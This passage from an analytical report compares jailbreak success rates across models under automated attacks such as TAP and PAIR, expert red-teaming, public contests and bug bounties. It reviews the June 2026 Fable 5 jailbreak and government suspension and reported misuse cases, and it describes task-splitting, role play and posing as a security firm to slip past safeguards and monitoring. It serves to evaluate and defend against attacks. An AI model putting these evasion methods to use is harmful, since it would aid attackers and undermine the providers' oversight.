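| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 91% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 56% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 76% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 5% of the requests under TAP, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Both results can be true because TAP can write a new prompt for each request, while FAR.AI required one combination to work on most of a domain. Franco's requests also cover a wider range of subjects, with ten broad kinds of harm. Attempts on Fable 5 succeeded far more often for misinformation (21.7%) than for cybersecurity (0.3%). FAR.AI tested only the most dangerous subjects, where developers have also put most of their effort.

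Franco notes that Fable 5 often returned nothing. When only prompts that got a reply are counted, TAP did about as well against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, and Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this search is largely a higher refusal rate. For a defender, though, an empty reply is a success, and counting only answered prompts may leave out the most dangerous ones. The first column of results is therefore the better measure of what an attacker would get, while the adjusted figures are more useful for identifying which safeguard blocked the attacks.

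Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, but argues that this doesn't explain the gap between their results, because a better attacker should help both methods about equally and the gap was large only for the rewrite. That argument is weak because a single rewrite depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for poor writing by trying again. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show whether the change of attacker caused the gap.

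The ranking also depends partly on the judges. The strictest of the five confirmed 20% of the apparent successes and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Fable 5 was the safest model however many votes Franco required to confirm a success. The least safe was Opus 4.8 when he required one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 when he required three or more.

About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first round of the search. Franco describes the successes as cheap, but abandoned a PAIR campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

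Franco also warns that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates like these would produce a steady stream of harmful output. But the rates apply to harmful requests from someone running an attack program, and ordinary users send few of those. Estimating how much harmful output would result requires knowing how many people attack the model, which this study doesn't measure.

### Hours of expert work

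Within six months, the time that specialists at the UK AI Security Institute needed to break some models rose 42-fold, to 7 hours. But according to Davies, who leads this work, the team has broken every system it has tested. The specialists can use any method, so the results cover unpublished tricks and searches with feedback.

If the specialists improved over those six months, the rise understates how much the safeguards improved. Davies describes attacks as becoming more sophisticated as defenses get better. The time to a first success also depends a lot on luck. If a team were equally likely to succeed in any minute, and two models were equally secure, the second attempt would still take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain if each figure comes from a single success.

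The recorded times can't show that a safeguard is unbreakable, because timing ends only when someone succeeds. A team that gave up after 50 hours would learn only that breaking the model takes longer than that.

### Competitions and bug bounties

Competitions recruit thousands of volunteers to attack models, instead of relying on a few specialists. The company Gray Swan runs contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. It relaunched them in October 2026, with $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

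Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only about a quarter of participants (1,179) broke any model, though the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times each. The 2.8% success rate therefore averages many people who never succeeded with a minority who succeeded often, so it describes neither a typical volunteer nor a skilled attacker. Participants can also reuse a working prompt, so several breaks may come from the same weakness.

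Competitions are valuable for their variety, because thousands of people try ideas that no research team would list. Gray Swan uses the attacks they find in its own tests, which also cover models newer than those in FAR.AI's July results. The table shows the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
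| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These gaps between companies are far smaller than in FAR.AI's test, but the two tests measure different things. Gray Swan measured how often a single attempt succeeds, while FAR.AI looked for prompts that work on most of a domain. A single-attempt rate also doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If GPT-6.2 Astra fails 1.4% of the time on chemical weapons requests, its failure rate after 100 attempts per request could be anywhere from 1.4% to about 76%, depending on how evenly the failures are spread across requests.

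Bug bounties pay people for each weakness they report. A valid report proves that a jailbreak exists and gives the developer a chance to fix the problem before others find it. A lack of reports proves little unless the developer also publishes how much effort people put into searching, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Even then, someone who finds a jailbreak may prefer to keep or sell it, especially if the reward is small.

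### The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, Davies wrote on X that within a few hours of access, the Institute had developed a jailbreak that got harmful answers to single questions. The Institute's earlier times for jailbreaking well-defended models were similar. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Davies also reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

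Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for trusted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

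Public accounts differ on which jailbreak led to the order. SiliconANGLE linked the order to the Institute's announcement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 search for security flaws in software, which its safeguards should have blocked. The Center's account is later and fits Anthropic's description better, since Anthropic referred to a narrow jailbreak, while Davies referred to progress towards a universal one. But neither article quotes the government's evidence.

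The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, which Anthropic described as highly accurate. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks later, so its clean result applies to the model with the new safeguards and can't show how the June 9 version would have performed.

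### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued against the order, saying that the government's evidence was verbal and concerned "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It also argued that the jailbreak gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models did.

The first argument is about breadth, which is a poor measure of harm by itself. A prompt that works for only one kind of task would fail FAR.AI's 75% threshold, but it could be very dangerous if that task were finding serious flaws in widely used software. All else being equal, a universal jailbreak is worse because an attacker can find it once and use it for many purposes, but an attacker with a single goal doesn't need one.

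The second argument is stronger, if true, because withdrawing one model achieves little when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anyone with access to the jailbreak could test whether they can by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5 and to other public models, and comparing how many real flaws each finds. The tasks would need to be hard, because the government was worried about what a more capable model could do. Without published results from such a test, outsiders can't tell whether the order was proportionate.

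The episode also showed why regulators need a severity scale for jailbreaks. The Institute has broken every system it has tested, so requiring the withdrawal of any model with a known jailbreak would eventually remove them all. Anthropic called for a shared way to assess jailbreaks, and Fortune (2026) describes a plan for a common scoring system and a shared response playbook. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft that includes a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

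A standard definition would make results easier to compare, but a useful score must also account for what the jailbroken model can do, how much effort the jailbreak takes and whether other models give the same help. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in the outcome, since a lenient scale would let them keep selling a model after someone jailbreaks it.

### Consequences for later releases

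According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and fix them, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Fortune reports that the company also said it would let federal authorities test frontier models for weaknesses before release.

On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar worries about cybersecurity. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process a long-term default. Within three weeks of Fable 5's release, jailbreaks had become a reason to withdraw one company's products and delay another's.

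Testing before release gives evaluators time to find jailbreaks while few people can use them. The Institute's experience with Fable 5 suggests that a few hours may be enough to find some. But a short test by specialists may miss jailbreaks that thousands of users would find over several months, so a model that passes still needs monitoring after release.

### Reports of real misuse

Anthropic's 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the clearest public case of an attacker dividing a task. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators broke their attacks into small tasks that looked innocent and gave them to the model without revealing the full purpose. They also posed as a security company doing defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them.

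This case confirms that dividing a task can work outside the laboratory. The attackers also used role play, so the case doesn't show how much each technique contributed. It also shows that a provider can sometimes discover such a campaign, though Anthropic did so only after the attackers had got into some of their targets.

In other reports, it is harder to tell whether there was an attack at all. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Much legitimate biology could also support such weapons. A provider may therefore be right to block a conversation even if the person had no harmful aim, so a count of blocked conversations can include people who were not attackers.

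Some misuse involves a huge number of requests but no jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Copying a model's abilities requires many answers, but most of them can be ones the model would give to anyone. As with a divided task, the pattern of traffic is more likely to reveal the misuse than any single message.

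Timm and colleagues list further cases, in which lone attackers used models to plan shootings and bombings and a terrorist group used them in its operations. These cases don't by themselves show that anyone needed a jailbreak, because a model may answer an ordinary-looking question from someone planning an attack. For attackers who do need one, some models are easy to jailbreak, as Struppek and colleagues found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

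### Why known cases can't show how common attacks are

The public learns of an attack only if someone detects it and then decides to disclose it. If N attacks take place, a provider detects a share d of them and discloses a share r of those it detects, the expected number of public cases is

N × d × r

Five public cases could therefore mean ten attacks if the provider detects and discloses half of them, or 5,000 if only one in a thousand becomes public. Outsiders don't know what share of attacks is detected or disclosed. A rise in reported cases is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more attacks, better monitoring or more disclosure.

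Publicly reported attacks are also unlikely to be typical. An attacker who sends hundreds of similar messages is easy to notice, while one who divides a task among unconnected accounts may leave no visible pattern, so reports may underrepresent divided tasks. Companies may also prefer to publish cases in which they stopped the attacker, or cases dramatic enough to interest the public. Providers have no records of what people do with models they have downloaded.

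A provider could estimate its own detection rate by paying testers to carry out realistic attacks without warning the monitoring team. If the team noticed 20 of 100 planted attacks, d would be about 20% for attacks of that kind. The provider could then divide the number of real attacks detected by 0.2 for a rough estimate of the total. The estimate would be too low if real attackers were better at hiding than the testers, and it would leave out any type of attack the testers hadn't thought of.
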